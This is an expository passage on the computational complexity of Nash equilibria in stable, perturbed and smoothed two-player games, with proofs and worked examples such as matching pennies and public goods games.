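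Suppose each player has two strategies, with payoffs 1 and $1-\delta$ whatever the opponent does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the better strategy, and it is strict, meaning that any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. But a player who chooses the worse strategy with probability $r$ has a regret of only $r\delta$. When ε ≥ δ, every pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium, including the one in which both players always choose the worse strategy. When ε is smaller, $r$ can still be as large as ε/δ, so with δ = 0.001, each player in a 0.0001-equilibrium can choose the worse strategy 10% of the time.

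So a game with a unique equilibrium can be very unstable and still trivial to solve. Here one only has to delete the worse strategies. The instability also depends on the kind of approximation, since for ε < δ the only *well-supported* ε-equilibrium is the exact one.

### How small Δ can be

Suppose $x^*$ leaves out some row $i$, and let the row player instead play row $i$ with probability α and draw from $x^*$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Both players are playing best responses whenever the row player draws from $x^*$, so neither can gain more than α by deviating. The new pair is therefore an α-equilibrium at distance α from $(x^*,y^*)$. Setting α = ε shows that Δ must be at least ε whenever the central equilibrium leaves out a strategy.

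This argument fails if both players use every strategy at the central equilibrium, but a linear program can find such an equilibrium directly because its support is known. Even then, Δ cannot be much smaller than ε. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so moving one player's strategy by a distance α changes any expected payoff by at most α. If both players move that far from an equilibrium, a player's best-response payoff rises by at most α and their actual payoff falls by at most 2α, so their regret is at most 3α. Every pair within ε/3 of an exact equilibrium is therefore an ε-equilibrium, so Δ ≥ ε/3 unless the ball of radius Δ already contains every pair of strategies.

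### Stable games have concentrated equilibria

Awasthi and colleagues proved that every (ε,Δ)-approximation-stable game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac1\Delta\right)\log n\right)$$

strategies. Searching over supports of this size takes time $n$ raised to that power. The sampling theorem, which holds for all games, gives $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, so stability reduces the exponent by a factor of about $\Delta^2$, up to a logarithm. At Δ = 1 the condition is empty and the two bounds agree.

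The proof shows that a stable game's central equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$ cannot spread much of its probability thinly over many strategies. Let $S$ be a large constant times $(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2\log n$. Suppose some part of $x^*$ has total probability above 4Δ, and no single strategy holds more than a $1/S$ share of it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to a random split of these strategies into two groups shows that, for some split, no column's advantage over $y^*$ rises by as much as ε/Δ when the row player draws from one group instead of the other.

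Suppose the row player moves probability Δ from one group to the other. The row player has no regret, because every row in use is still a best response to $y^*$. The column player's regret is less than Δ · ε/Δ = ε. The new pair is thus an ε-equilibrium at distance Δ from $(x^*,y^*)$, and it remains one if the row player moves slightly more than Δ. This contradicts stability, so $x^*$ has no such part.

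One can therefore remove the strategies of $x^*$ one at a time, heaviest first. As long as more than 4Δ of the probability remains, the heaviest remaining strategy has more than a $1/S$ share of it, so at most about $S\ln(1/4\Delta)$ removals bring the remainder down to 4Δ. About $S$ samples from the remainder then reproduce its payoffs to within ε/(8Δ). Because the remainder has weight at most 4Δ, the error in the full payoffs is at most ε/2. Doing the same for $y^*$ gives a well-supported ε-equilibrium, by the reasoning in the sampling theorem.

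For fixed ε and Δ, this only improves the constant in the exponent, and the search still takes quasi-polynomial time. The constant is also large, because the proof uses a value of $S$ of about $1{,}600(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2\ln(2n)$. With Δ = 2ε and 10,000 strategies, $S$ is about 63,000, which is more than the number of strategies. Stability helps much more when ε shrinks as the game grows. In an example from Balcan and Braverman, ε = $1/\sqrt n$ and Δ = 10ε. The general bound then exceeds $n$, while the bound for stable games grows only as $(\log n)^2$.

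Balcan and Braverman also note that the search does not need Δ as an input. It can try supports of increasing size and stop at the first well-supported ε-equilibrium, so on an unstable game it does no worse than the general bound. But without knowing Δ, one cannot tell how close the result is to an exact equilibrium.

### Polynomial time when Δ is below 2ε

Awasthi and colleagues proved that if Δ ≤ 2ε − 6ε², the game has an $O(\varepsilon)$-equilibrium in which each player uses $O(1/\varepsilon)$ strategies. Searching for such an equilibrium therefore takes time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is polynomial for each fixed ε.

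To see why, suppose some group of rows has total probability $t$ in $x^*$, with $t$ between Δ and Δ + ε. Let $g$ be the strategy that draws from $x^*$ but only within this group, and let $s = \Delta/(1-t)$. The row player can move probability Δ out of the group or into it, which gives, respectively,

$$x' = (1+s)\,x^* - s\,g, \qquad x'' = (1-s)\,x^* + s\,g .$$

Let $V$ be the column player's equilibrium payoff. No column earns more than $V$ against $x^*$, so no column earns more than $(1+s)V$ against $x'$, or more than $(1-s)V + s$ against $x''$. Since $x'$ and $x''$ average to $x^*$, the payoffs of $y^*$ against them sum to $2V$. The column player's two regrets therefore sum to at most $s$. The row player has no regret in either case, so stability requires both of the column player's regrets to be at least ε. Hence $s \ge 2\varepsilon$, that is, $\Delta \ge 2\varepsilon(1-t)$. Since $t$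 is less than 3ε, Δ exceeds 2ε − 6ε², which contradicts the assumption.

Therefore no group of rows can have a total probability between Δ and Δ + ε. The rows with probability at most ε must have a total below Δ, because otherwise adding them up one at a time would produce a total in that range. Fewer than 1/ε rows remain. Dropping these low-probability rows, and the columns with probability at most ε, and rescaling the rest gives a strategy pair within Δ of the equilibrium. Every strategy it uses was a best response at the equilibrium, and payoffs have shifted by at most Δ, so the pair is a well-supported 2Δ-equilibrium, with 2Δ < 4ε.

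The condition is narrow. Matching pennies meets it for small ε, but rock-paper-scissors does not. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 1/2, a player who moves probability 2ε from paper to rock lets the opponent gain only ε by switching strategy, so Δ is at least 2ε. Awasthi and colleagues found that Δ = 4ε is enough for every ε up to 1/6.

They asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when Δ is a larger power of ε, such as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. When Δ is on the order of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, one probably does not. Balcan and Braverman proved that finding an ε-equilibrium when Δ = $8\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is as hard as finding an $(8\varepsilon)^{1/4}$-equilibrium of an arbitrary game. For ε = 1/80,000, where Δ is about 0.48, a polynomial-time algorithm would find a 0.1-equilibrium of every bimatrix game, a much better approximation than the 0.3095 that Li and Li achieved. Under ETH for PPAD, Rubinstein's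 theorem rules out such an algorithm once ε is small enough. The cases between 2ε and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ remain open.

### Stable games that still need about log n strategies

Even in stable games, approximate equilibria can require supports of size logarithmic in $n$. For every Δ ≤ 1/2 and infinitely many $n$, Awasthi and colleagues construct a stable game with ε = Δ²/32 in which each player's support has at least $(1-\Delta)\log_2 n$ strategies in every ε-equilibrium.

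The construction is a symmetric variant of the game in which one player names an item and the other names a set. Here each player can name either one of their own $k = \log_2 n$ items or a set containing a fraction 1/2 − Δ/4 of the opponent's items. If one player names a set and the other names an item, the first wins 1 if the set contains the item, and otherwise the second wins 1. If both name items or both name sets, each gets 1/2.

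At the central equilibrium both players choose uniformly among their items, and naming a set would win less than half the time. If a player's choice of items is far from uniform, some set contains the chosen item more than half the time. If a player names sets too often, the opponent can earn more than 1/2 by choosing items uniformly. Payoffs always sum to 1 and either player can guarantee 1/2, so in both cases some player's regret exceeds ε. Every ε-equilibrium is therefore within Δ of uniform play on the $k$ items, so each player must use at least $(1-\Delta)k$ of them. With Δ = 1/2 and about a million strategies, each player must use at least ten items.

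In these games $(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2 = 32/\varepsilon$, so the upper bound on the support size is of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)\log n$. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the support grows with $n$, but not on how it grows with $1/\varepsilon$. A linear program solves these games because their payoffs sum to 1, but Awasthi and colleagues note that one can modify them so that $A+B$ is not constant and has high rank.

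### The inverse condition

Awasthi and colleagues also studied *(ε,Δ)-smooth* games, which have an exact equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ such that every strategy pair within distance Δ of it is an ε-equilibrium. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an (ε/Δ)-equilibrium of any such game.

Let the row player move probability Δ from $x^*$ to an arbitrary row $i$. The result is still an ε-equilibrium, so the move costs the row player at most ε, and row $i$ must earn at least $v - \varepsilon/\Delta$ against $y^*$, where $v$ is the row player's equilibrium payoff. This holds for every row, and the same argument applies to every column. The algorithm therefore has no supports to guess and only has to solve the linear program

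$$v - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta} \le (Ay)_i \le v \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad w - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta} \le (B^{T}x)_j \le w \ \text{ for all } j,$$

for mixed strategies $x$ and $y$ and numbers $v$ and $w$. The exact equilibrium is one solution. Any other solution is an (ε/Δ)-equilibrium, because no strategy of either player falls more than ε/Δ short of the best.

This improves on Li and Li's guarantee only if Δ is more than about 3.2ε, but the general argument above gives a radius of only ε/3. The game with the tiny gap δ meets this condition because every pair of strategies is a δ-equilibrium, but any guess would work as well there. Matching pennies does not meet it, because a small move by both players produces a regret larger than the move. The linear program still solves matching pennies exactly if ε/Δ is replaced by 0, since every strategy is a best response at the game's equilibrium.

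### Recognising a stable game

For constant-sum games, Balcan and Braverman gave a randomised algorithm that estimates stability in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy α. With high probability it returns a Δ for which the game is (α/2, 2Δ)-stable but not (α, Δ/2)-stable. In these games, any strategy that guarantees its player nearly the equilibrium payoff is part of some approximate equilibrium, so the algorithm can treat the players separately. For each player, it looks for the strategy farthest from a reference equilibrium among those that guarantee a payoff within α of the equilibrium payoff.

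Distance involves absolute values, which a linear program cannot maximise directly. The algorithm avoids this by using a reference α-equilibrium that uses only about $(\log n)/\alpha^2$ strategies. It solves one linear program for each way of choosing which of these strategies gain probability and which lose it, while all other strategies can only gain. This takes $n^{O(1/\alpha^2)}$ programs.

For general bimatrix games, checking this property is probably much harder. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) studies the problem of deciding whether a game has two ε-equilibria at least a given distance apart. Solving this problem for every distance would determine the best Δ to within a factor of 2. For each constant ε < 1/8, the paper encodes a satisfiability problem in a game where each player has one special strategy, and the two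 special strategies form an exact equilibrium. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has another ε-equilibrium at distance 1 from this one; otherwise, every ε-equilibrium is within 1/7 of it.

Under ETH, telling these cases apart takes time $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in 2026, but the reduction still works under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT on $m$ variables needs time $2^{m/(\log m)^c}$ for some constant $c$, which their 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict. The tilde in the bound already covers the loss from using this weaker assumption.

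Some natural games that seem predictable are unstable. In a two-player public goods game that Balcan and Braverman describe, each player contributes between 0 and $n-1$ dollars and gets back 75 cents for every dollar that either contributes. The only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing. After rescaling payoffs by $1/n$, contributing $i$ dollars lowers a player's payoff by $0.25i/n$. So with $n = 100$ and ε = 0.01, both players contributing four dollars is an ε-equilibrium. Its variation distance from the exact equilibrium is 1, the maximum, because variation distance ignores how similar two strategies are.

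Games with several distant equilibria fail for a different reason. Suppose two people can each stay home, for a payoff of 1/2, or go to one of several meeting places, for a payoff of 1 if the other person is there and 0 otherwise. Both going to the same place is an equilibrium, and so is both staying home. No single ball of radius below 1 contains them all, even though each pure equilibrium is strict by a wide margin. Balcan and Braverman object that requiring a single ball excludes most common games, and their own conditions let different approximate equilibria be close to different exact ones.

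## Games whose equilibria move little when payoffs change

The payoffs in a model are usually estimates. If two companies are thinking of entering a market, their profits may depend on the future price of oil, so the game an analyst writes down differs slightly from the one the companies play. Its equilibria are useful predictions only if small errors in the payoffs do not move them far. In a 2010 manuscript and its 2017 journal version, Balcan and Braverman defined a class of games that meet this requirement and showed that approximate equilibria are easier to find in them.

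### The definition

A bimatrix game is *(ε,Δ)-perturbation-stable* if, whenever each payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the changed game is within variation distance Δ of some equilibrium of the original. The changed payoffs may fall outside the interval from 0 to 1. Equilibria of changed games may be near different equilibria of the original, so a game with several distant equilibria can be stable.

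In matching pennies, let $g$ be the row player's advantage from heads over tails when the column player shows heads, and let $h$ be the advantage from tails over heads when the column player shows tails. Both are 1 in the original game. Each is a difference of two entries, so changing the entries by at most ε leaves $g$ and $h$ between $1-2\varepsilon$ and $1+2\varepsilon$. For ε < 1/2 both stay positive, as do the column player's corresponding advantages, so the only equilibrium is still mixed. The column player must show heads with the probability $q$ that makes the row player indifferent:

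$$q\,g = (1-q)\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{h}{g+h} \le \frac{1+2\varepsilon}{2} = \frac12 + \varepsilon .$$

The lower bound $1/2-\varepsilon$ follows in the same way, and so do the bounds on the row player's probabilities. Matching pennies is therefore (ε,ε)-perturbation-stable.

### Changed payoffs and changed incentives

Balcan and Braverman connected perturbation stability, which concerns errors in the payoffs, with approximation stability, which concerns players who do not quite maximise their payoffs. They proved that a strategy pair $(x,y)$ is an exact equilibrium of some game whose entries differ from those of $(A,B)$ by at most ε if and only if it is a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium of $(A,B)$.

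Suppose $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium of the changed game, where the row player earns $v'$. Restoring the original entries changes each row's payoff against $y$ by at most ε. Rows in the support of $x$ then give a payoff of at least $v'-\varepsilon$, and no row gives more than $v'+\varepsilon$. Every row in the support of $x$ is therefore within 2ε of the best response, and the same holds for the columns.

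For the converse, let $(x,y)$ be a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium and let $v$ be the largest payoff of any row against $y$. Each row $i$ in the support of $x$ earns $v - s_i$ against $y$, where $s_i$ is between 0 and 2ε. We add $s_i - \varepsilon$, which lies between −ε and ε, to every entry in that row, and subtract ε from every entry in the rows outside the support. Each row in the support now earns exactly $v-\varepsilon$, and no other row earns more. After the same adjustment to the column player's payoffs, $(x,y)$ is an exact equilibrium.

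A game is thus (ε,Δ)-perturbation-stable exactly when every well-supported 2ε-equilibrium is within Δ of an exact equilibrium. Approximation stability requires this of all 2ε-equilibria, including those that are not well-supported, so it is the stronger condition. The difference can be large. In the game with a tiny gap δ between each player's two strategies, changing each payoff by less than δ/2 cannot reverse the ranking of the strategies, so the equilibrium does not move. Yet for ε just below δ/2, the game has 2ε-equilibria in which both players almost always choose the worse strategy.

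This kind of stability can disappear abruptly. In the public goods game, where a player loses 25 cents net on each dollar contributed, contributing nothing remains the only equilibrium if the error in every payoff is below 12.5 cents. Slightly larger errors can make contributing one dollar better than contributing nothing whatever the other player does, which moves the equilibrium by the maximum distance of 1. Balcan and Braverman showed that an error of just over 25 cents in a single payoff has the same effect.

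If a game has a unique equilibrium and some player mixes in it, Δ cannot be smaller than ε, at least for small ε. Suppose that player moves probability ε between two of the strategies they mix. The opponent's payoff from each strategy changes by at most ε, so the new pair of mixed strategies is a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium, and therefore an exact equilibrium of a game whose entries have changed by at most ε. Matching pennies has Δ = ε, so it is as stable as such a game can be.

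### Searching for small supports

Balcan and Braverman proved that if a game is (ε/2,Δ)-perturbation-stable with ε ≤ Δ, and has at most $n^{O((\Delta/\varepsilon)^2)}$ exact equilibria, then it has a well-supported ε-equilibrium whose supports have size at most of order $(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2\log(1+1/\Delta)\log n$. Awasthi and colleagues had obtained the same bound under their stronger condition. Balcan and Braverman again suppose that an equilibrium strategy $x^*$ spreads too much probability (here more than 8Δ) thinly over many rows, and move probability between two random groups of these rows to get another well-supported ε-equilibrium. With several equilibria, however, the new strategy might be far from $x^*$ but close to another equilibrium, which would not contradict stability.

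To exclude this, the proof moves probability 3Δ and shows that a random split is very unlikely to bring the strategy closer to any particular equilibrium by Δ or more. Equilibria within 2Δ of $x^*$ are then too close to $x^*$ to be within Δ of the new strategy, and those more than 4Δ from $x^*$ are too far away. The rest are at least 2Δ from $x^*$, and the move brings the strategy closer to them by less than Δ. The new strategy is therefore more than Δ from every equilibrium, which contradicts stability. The argument adds up a small probability of failure for each equilibrium, so it needs a limit on their number.

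The limit on the number of equilibria is harmless in some games and restrictive in others. In the game where two people can stay home or go to one of $n-1$ meeting places, there are only $n(n+1)/2$ equilibria, one for each action and one for each pair of actions. If they cannot stay home and there are $n$ places, it is an equilibrium for both to mix evenly over the same nonempty set of places, so there are $2^n-1$ equilibria. A game whose payoffs are all equal is perfectly stable because every strategy pair is an equilibrium, but the theorem does not cover it because it has infinitely many equilibria. Balcan and Braverman leave open whether the limit can be relaxed.

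The algorithm searches over supports of the permitted size, and by stability, any well-supported ε-equilibrium it finds is within Δ of an exact equilibrium. The running time is $n$ raised to the bound on the supports, so its exponent is the one for general games multiplied by $\Delta^2\log(1+1/\Delta)$, ignoring constants. This factor is about 0.0005 for Δ = 0.01, 0.024 for Δ = 0.1 and 0.7 for Δ = 1, where the gain has vanished. With the large constants in the proof, the gain vanishes sooner, and the supports are smaller than the $12(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ strategies of Lipton and colleagues only when Δ is below about 0.04.

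The running time for stable games has a smaller exponent than is possible for general games when Δ is a fixed power of ε and ε shrinks at least as fast as some power of $1/\log n$ but stays above $1/\sqrt n$. Golowich ruled out such a saving for general games under ETH for PPAD.

The argument about thinly spread probability applies to every exact equilibrium, so each one lies within 8Δ of a strategy pair with small supports. Balcan and Braverman use this to find a set of approximate equilibria that includes one within 8Δ of each exact equilibrium. This helps an analyst who wants to know all the outcomes a game allows.

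### When the input is only an estimate

The guarantee still holds if the algorithm is given only an estimate $G'$ of the real game $G$. Suppose $G$ is stable as above, and each entry of $G'$ is within ε/6 of the true value. Because stability under changes of ε/2 implies stability under smaller changes, $G$ has a well-supported ε/3-equilibrium with small supports. Replacing $G$ with $G'$ changes the payoff of each pure strategy by at most ε/6, so the payoff gap between any two pure strategies grows by at most ε/3. The same strategy pair is therefore a well-supported 2ε/3-equilibrium of $G'$.

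The algorithm searches $G'$ for a well-supported 2ε/3-equilibrium with small supports, and at least one exists. Whichever one it finds, going back to $G$ adds at most another ε/3 to the gaps, so the pair is a well-supported ε-equilibrium of $G$. By stability, that pair is within Δ of an exact equilibrium of $G$, even though the algorithm uses only the payoffs of $G'$.

Without stability, even an exact solution of the estimated game can be useless. Suppose each player has two strategies, 0 and 1, and when the players choose $i$ and $j$, the row player earns $1-\delta(i+j)$ and the column player loses the same amount, where $\delta>0$. The row player prefers 0 and the column player prefers 1, so the only equilibrium is (0,1). If the row player instead earns $1-\delta(2-i-j)$, and the column player still loses that amount, no payoff changes by more than $2\delta$, but the only equilibrium is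 now (1,0). Linear programming solves both of these zero-sum games exactly, but when $\delta$ is smaller than the error in the payoffs, the solution does not predict what the players will do.

### Uniform stability

Balcan and Braverman obtained a much larger improvement for games that remain stable as ε shrinks. They call a game *t-uniformly perturbation-stable*, for $t \ge 1$, if for some $\varepsilon_0 = 1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$ it is (ε,tε)-perturbation-stable for every ε ≤ ε₀. Small errors in the payoffs then move the equilibria by at most about $t$ times the size of the errors.

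Suppose the goal is an ε-equilibrium with ε = $1/n^c$. If this ε is larger than $\varepsilon_0$, the algorithm can aim for an $\varepsilon_0$-equilibrium instead, which is also an ε-equilibrium. Substituting Δ = tε into the bound on the supports cancels the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(t^2\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{t\varepsilon}\right)\log n\right) = O\!\left(t^2(\log n)^2\right)$$

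for fixed $c$. If $t$ is at most a power of $\log n$, and the game has at most $n^{O(t^2)}$ equilibria, the search takes quasi-polynomial time. The sampling theorem's bound for general games exceeds the number of strategies once $c$ is at least 1/2. The saving does not extend to exact equilibria, because the exponent still grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and recovering an exact equilibrium can require an exponentially small ε.

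General games probably do not allow such a speed-up, because Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding $1/n^c$-equilibria is PPAD-hard. If some PPAD problem needs more than quasi-polynomial time, the games their reduction produces cannot all be uniformly stable with $t$ a power of $\log n$ and few equilibria. This assumption is weaker than ETH for PPAD. Balcan and Braverman leave open how stable the games from hardness proofs are, including whether they satisfy the condition for any Δ below 1.

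Several familiar games are uniformly stable. Matching pennies has $t = 1$, and so does the public goods game, whose equilibrium does not move when ε < 1/(8n). The meeting game has $t = 4$. In any well-supported ε-equilibrium of that game with ε < 1/6, a player goes to a place only if the other is there with probability at least 1/2 − ε. If that probability exceeds 1/2 + ε, both players go there for certain. Otherwise each player goes to at most two places, each with probability within ε of 1/2, so their strategies are within 2ε of an exact equilibrium. When payoffs change by at most ε, any equilibrium of the new game is a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium of the original, so the equilibria move by at most 4ε.

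All of these games can be solved by hand, so they do not show that the algorithm is useful in practice. The theorem is more informative about hard games. If such games have few equilibria, a small change in their payoffs must be able to move an equilibrium by much more than the size of that change.

### When stability is too weak to help

The proof that stable games become about as hard as general ones once Δ is about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ hides an arbitrary game $(A,B)$ inside a stable one. Let $\gamma = (8\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, assume γ ≤ 1/10, and give each player one new strategy, with these payoffs:

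| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Column: original strategy $j$ | Column: new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Row: original strategy $i$ | $1-\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2}A_{ij}$, $\ \frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2}B_{ij}$ | 0, 1 |
| Row: new strategy | 0, $2\gamma$ | $2\gamma$, 0 |

This is a lopsided version of matching pennies. The row player wants both players to choose the same kind of strategy, original or new, and the column player wants them to choose different kinds. Balcan and Braverman showed that in every γ²-equilibrium, each player chooses the original strategies with a total probability between γ/2 and 4γ. In all these equilibria, both players therefore choose the new strategies nearly all the time. The equilibria lie within 4γ of one another, so the game is stable.

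Now take any ε-equilibrium of the larger game and look only at how the players behave when they choose original strategies. Suppose one of them could gain more than γ in the game $(A,B)$ by switching. In the larger game, the payoffs of $(A,B)$ appear multiplied by γ/2, and they matter only when both players choose original strategies, which happens with probability at least $(\gamma/2)^2$. The player could therefore gain more than

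$$\gamma\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\left(\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^4}{8} = \varepsilon,$$

which an ε-equilibrium does not allow. The behaviour on the original strategies is thus a γ-equilibrium of $(A,B)$. The construction works because a ball of radius 4γ leaves the last 4γ of probability free to move, and the hard game needs only that much.

Under ETH for PPAD, this reduction and Golowich's bound together imply that the running-time exponent for these stable games is at least about $(\log n)/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ as ε shrinks. The search over small supports has an exponent of about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which leaves a gap of about a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

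### Essential equilibria and other kinds of stability

Game theorists studied the effect of small payoff changes long before computer scientists did. Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he introduced essential equilibria in 1962, as *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* acknowledges. An equilibrium is *essential* if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium near it. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) calls the same property payoff-robustness. This property requires that an old equilibrium not disappear, whereas perturbation stability requires that no new equilibrium appear far from the old ones.

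A game can satisfy either requirement without the other. Suppose both players earn 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if the row player earns any positive amount from choosing the first strategy against the second, the first becomes strictly better and this equilibrium disappears, so it is not essential. The game is still (ε,2ε)-perturbation-stable for every ε < 1/2, because in any well-supported 2ε-equilibrium, if either player chooses the first strategy with probability above 2ε, both must choose it for certain. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) proves that, for every $k \ge 2$, some games with exactly $k$ equilibria have a different number after an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs.

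Conversely, the game with the tiny gap δ has an equilibrium that is essential for every positive δ, because sufficiently small payoff changes do not move it. But changes slightly larger than δ/2 can move it by the maximum distance. The definition of "essential" does not fix how small the changes must be, so it gives no number that an algorithm could use.

Both notions measure a change by its largest effect on any payoff, which is reasonable because each player has finitely many strategies. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) shows that when players choose from a continuum, a change to one player's payoff function that is arbitrarily small by this measure can destroy any equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions in these games depend on the slope of the payoff function, which can change a lot while its values hardly change.

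In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a different notion, *strategic stability*, which applies to sets of equilibria and supposes that players make small mistakes when carrying out their strategies. A stable set is a smallest closed set of equilibria such that, whatever the small mistakes, the disturbed game has an equilibrium near the set. Their related notion of hyperstability considers changes in payoffs instead. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (2023) points out that changes in payoffs can reproduce most of these small mistakes, so requirements based on payoffs are usually stricter.

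Evolutionary and dynamic stability concern how behaviour changes over time within a fixed game. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that a population can keep using when a small group of mutants tries another. Some games have none, and Kousha Etessami and Andreas Lochbihler proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard and coNP-hard. *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2018) explains that this problem seems harder than finding a Nash equilibrium because no quick way is known to check a proposed evolutionarily stable strategy, whereas a proposed Nash equilibrium can be checked quickly.

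An equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* under an adjustment process if play that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Matching pennies shows that this differs from stability under payoff changes. Its equilibrium moves as little as any unique mixed equilibrium can when payoffs change, but if strategies spread in proportion to how much better than average they do, play circles around the equilibrium without approaching it.

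### Selecting an equilibrium can be harder than finding one

The *index*, a sign that Lloyd Shapley assigned to equilibria in 1974, connects several of these notions. It applies to *nondegenerate* games, in which no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than strategies in its support. Each equilibrium has index +1 or −1, determined by the signs of determinants of the payoffs on its supports. The indices sum to +1, so every nondegenerate game has at least one equilibrium of index +1. If two people want to meet at one of two places, the two pure equilibria have index +1, and the one in which both toss a coin has index −1.

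All three equilibria in that example persist under small payoff changes, because any equilibrium with a nonzero index does. Under a broad class of adjustment processes, an isolated equilibrium can be asymptotically stable only if its index is +1, though an index of +1 does not guarantee stability. The equilibria with index +1 are also exactly those that can be made the game's only equilibrium by adding strategies that are worse replies at that equilibrium.

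Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete. PPADS resembles PPAD, but a solver must find the end of a path, whereas in PPAD the start of another path also counts as an answer. Every PPAD problem reduces to a PPADS problem, and no reduction in the other direction is known. Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of any index, and possibly harder.

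Membership in PPADS follows from the Lemke–Howson algorithm. The two ends of each of its paths have opposite signs, and the artificial starting point has sign −1. If we direct every path from its negative end to its positive end, the paths stop exactly at the equilibria of index +1.

To prove hardness, Kontogiannis and colleagues draw the graph of a path-following problem in the plane and construct a function with one fixed point at each relevant path end. Each fixed point's sign shows whether a path starts or stops there, and the reduction preserves this sign when it turns the function into a bimatrix game. One can then recover the end of a path from any equilibrium of index +1.

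The theorem concerns exact equilibria and assumes that the input game is nondegenerate, a property that is coNP-complete to check. The problem remains PPADS-complete without this assumption if the solver may instead return an equilibrium where the index is undefined. Whether a similar result holds for approximate equilibria is open.

How hard it is to select an equilibrium depends on the selection criterion. An equilibrium is *quasi-strict* if every unused strategy earns strictly less than the ones in use. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding one in a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete, so in the worst case it is no harder than finding an arbitrary Nash equilibrium. But finding the equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches after dropping a specified label is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial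 amount of memory.

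## Adding random noise to a hard game

Perturbation stability limits the effect of every small change in a game's payoffs. Unless every PPAD problem is easy, some two-player games without this property remain hard to solve even after a typical small change. Researchers had expected such changes to make these games easy, and they had proved something close to this for linear programs. If they had been right, hard games would be rare, and an analyst whose payoffs contain some natural noise would almost never meet one.

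### Smoothed analysis and the simplex method

The simplex method, in use since 1948, solves a linear program by moving between neighbouring corners of the region that the constraints define. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs on which it takes exponentially many steps. In practice, however, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Researchers showed that the method is fast on random linear programs, but random programs have none of the structure of real ones.

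Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng combined the two approaches in *smoothed analysis*. An adversary chooses the worst input, independent random noise of size σ then changes every number in it, and the analyst measures the expected running time on the result. For an algorithm that takes time $T(A,B)$ to find an equilibrium, the smoothed complexity is

$$\max_{\bar A,\bar B}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,T(\bar A+N_A,\ \bar B+N_B)\,\big],$$

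where $N_A$ and $N_B$ contain the noise. It is polynomial if it is at most a polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$. As σ approaches 0 this becomes worst-case analysis, and when the noise swamps the adversary's numbers it becomes average-case analysis.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. With $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, they bounded the number of steps by about $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered the bound to about $\sigma^{-1/2}d^{11/4}(\log n)^{7/4}$ and showed that no version of the method can improve the dependence on σ by more than logarithmic factors. The usual interpretation is that the linear programs on which the method is slow depend on precise details, which a little noise destroys.

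A similar result seemed likely for games. Like the simplex method, the Lemke–Howson algorithm moves along the edges of a polytope and is usually fast but takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Chen and colleagues, audiences at talks on smoothed analysis asked about this algorithm more than about anything else. Spielman and Teng conjectured that some algorithm finds equilibria of two-player games in smoothed polynomial time.

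### Stable, random and perturbed games

This conjecture is easy to confuse with claims about stable games or random games. Stability is a property of a single game. In a random game, all payoffs come from the same distribution, and there is usually an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two strategies. In a perturbed game, an adversary chooses the mean of each payoff and noise is then added. With σ = 0.01, a payoff with mean 0.9 almost certainly stays far above one with mean 0.2. A perturbed game therefore need not resemble a random one, and the noise may move its equilibria a long way.

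Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007), in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, gave a fast algorithm for random games, but their analysis requires every payoff to have the same mean, and this restriction is crucial. They noted, crediting A. Kalai, that if the method also worked for normally distributed payoffs with arbitrary means, one could find an approximate equilibrium of any game by adding a little noise to its payoffs, solving the noisy game and returning its equilibrium.

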